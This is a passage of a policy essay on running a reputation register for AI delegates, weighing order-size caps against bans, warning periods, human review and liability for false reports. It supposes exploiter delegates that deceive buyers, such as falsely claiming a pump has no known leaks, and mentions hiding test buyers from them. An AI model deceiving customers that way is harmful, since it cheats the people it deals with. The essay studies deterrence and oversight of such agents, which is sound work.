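Graded limits look best when many flags are wrong. Suppose a full ban costs each of the 49 innocent delegates its $2,000 monthly profit, or $98,000 in total. If each of the 16 exploiters would otherwise take $5,000 a month from customers, the ban prevents only $80,000 of harm. A cap on order size might cost the innocent delegates $200 each, or $9,800 in total, and still limit each exploiter to taking $500, which prevents $72,000 of harm. This comparison leaves out deterrence, which favours the ban, but a register could impose the cap at once and save the ban for proven cases.

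Some cases need a fast response. Since 24 July 2026, Mastercard has required banks to start investigating a suspected scam merchant within three days and to cut it off immediately if they confirm the scam, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance*. A temporary cap would protect customers during the investigation without prejudging the case.

Reasons should be specific enough to answer. "Told a buyer on 3 May that a pump had no known leaks" lets the pump shop look up the sale, which "deception" alone does not. The register can withhold the identities of its test buyers so that exploiters don't learn to recognise them.

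German law limits which unpaid debts a credit score may take into account. A debt may count if a court has confirmed it, the debtor has admitted it or a similar ground applies. Otherwise, the creditor must have sent two written demands and a warning, and the debtor must not have contested the claim. In a reputation system for AI delegates, a similar warning would give a wrongly accused delegate time to respond, but excluding all contested claims would be a mistake because an exploiter's delegate could contest everything automatically.

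Human review would be affordable at this error rate. Each round of testing on a register of a million delegates would produce 65,000 flags. If each flag took half an hour to review, one round a year would require about 18 full-time reviewers. Reviewers need access to the evidence and the power to overturn a flag, and they should not work for whoever made the accusation.

Liability is the hardest of these to set. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit bureau had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. One of the bureau's employees, a 17-year-old, had confused the contractor with one of its former workers. The bureau sent a correction but refused to say who had received the report, so the contractor couldn't reassure them itself. The US Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000, most of it punitive damages.

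The threat of such awards makes a register careful, but it can also deter cheated buyers from reporting, since they gain nothing by it. If fear of lawsuits cut the share of noticed harms that victims report from 70 to 50 percent, the chance that a later partner knows about a given harm would fall from 34 to 24 percent in the earlier example, even further below the 37 percent at which honesty becomes more profitable than cheating. The Fair Credit Reporting Act shields those who supply information from most defamation claims unless they acted with malice or meant to cause harm. A register of delegates could similarly penalise only reporters who knowingly or recklessly make false reports, and pay for honest mistakes itself.
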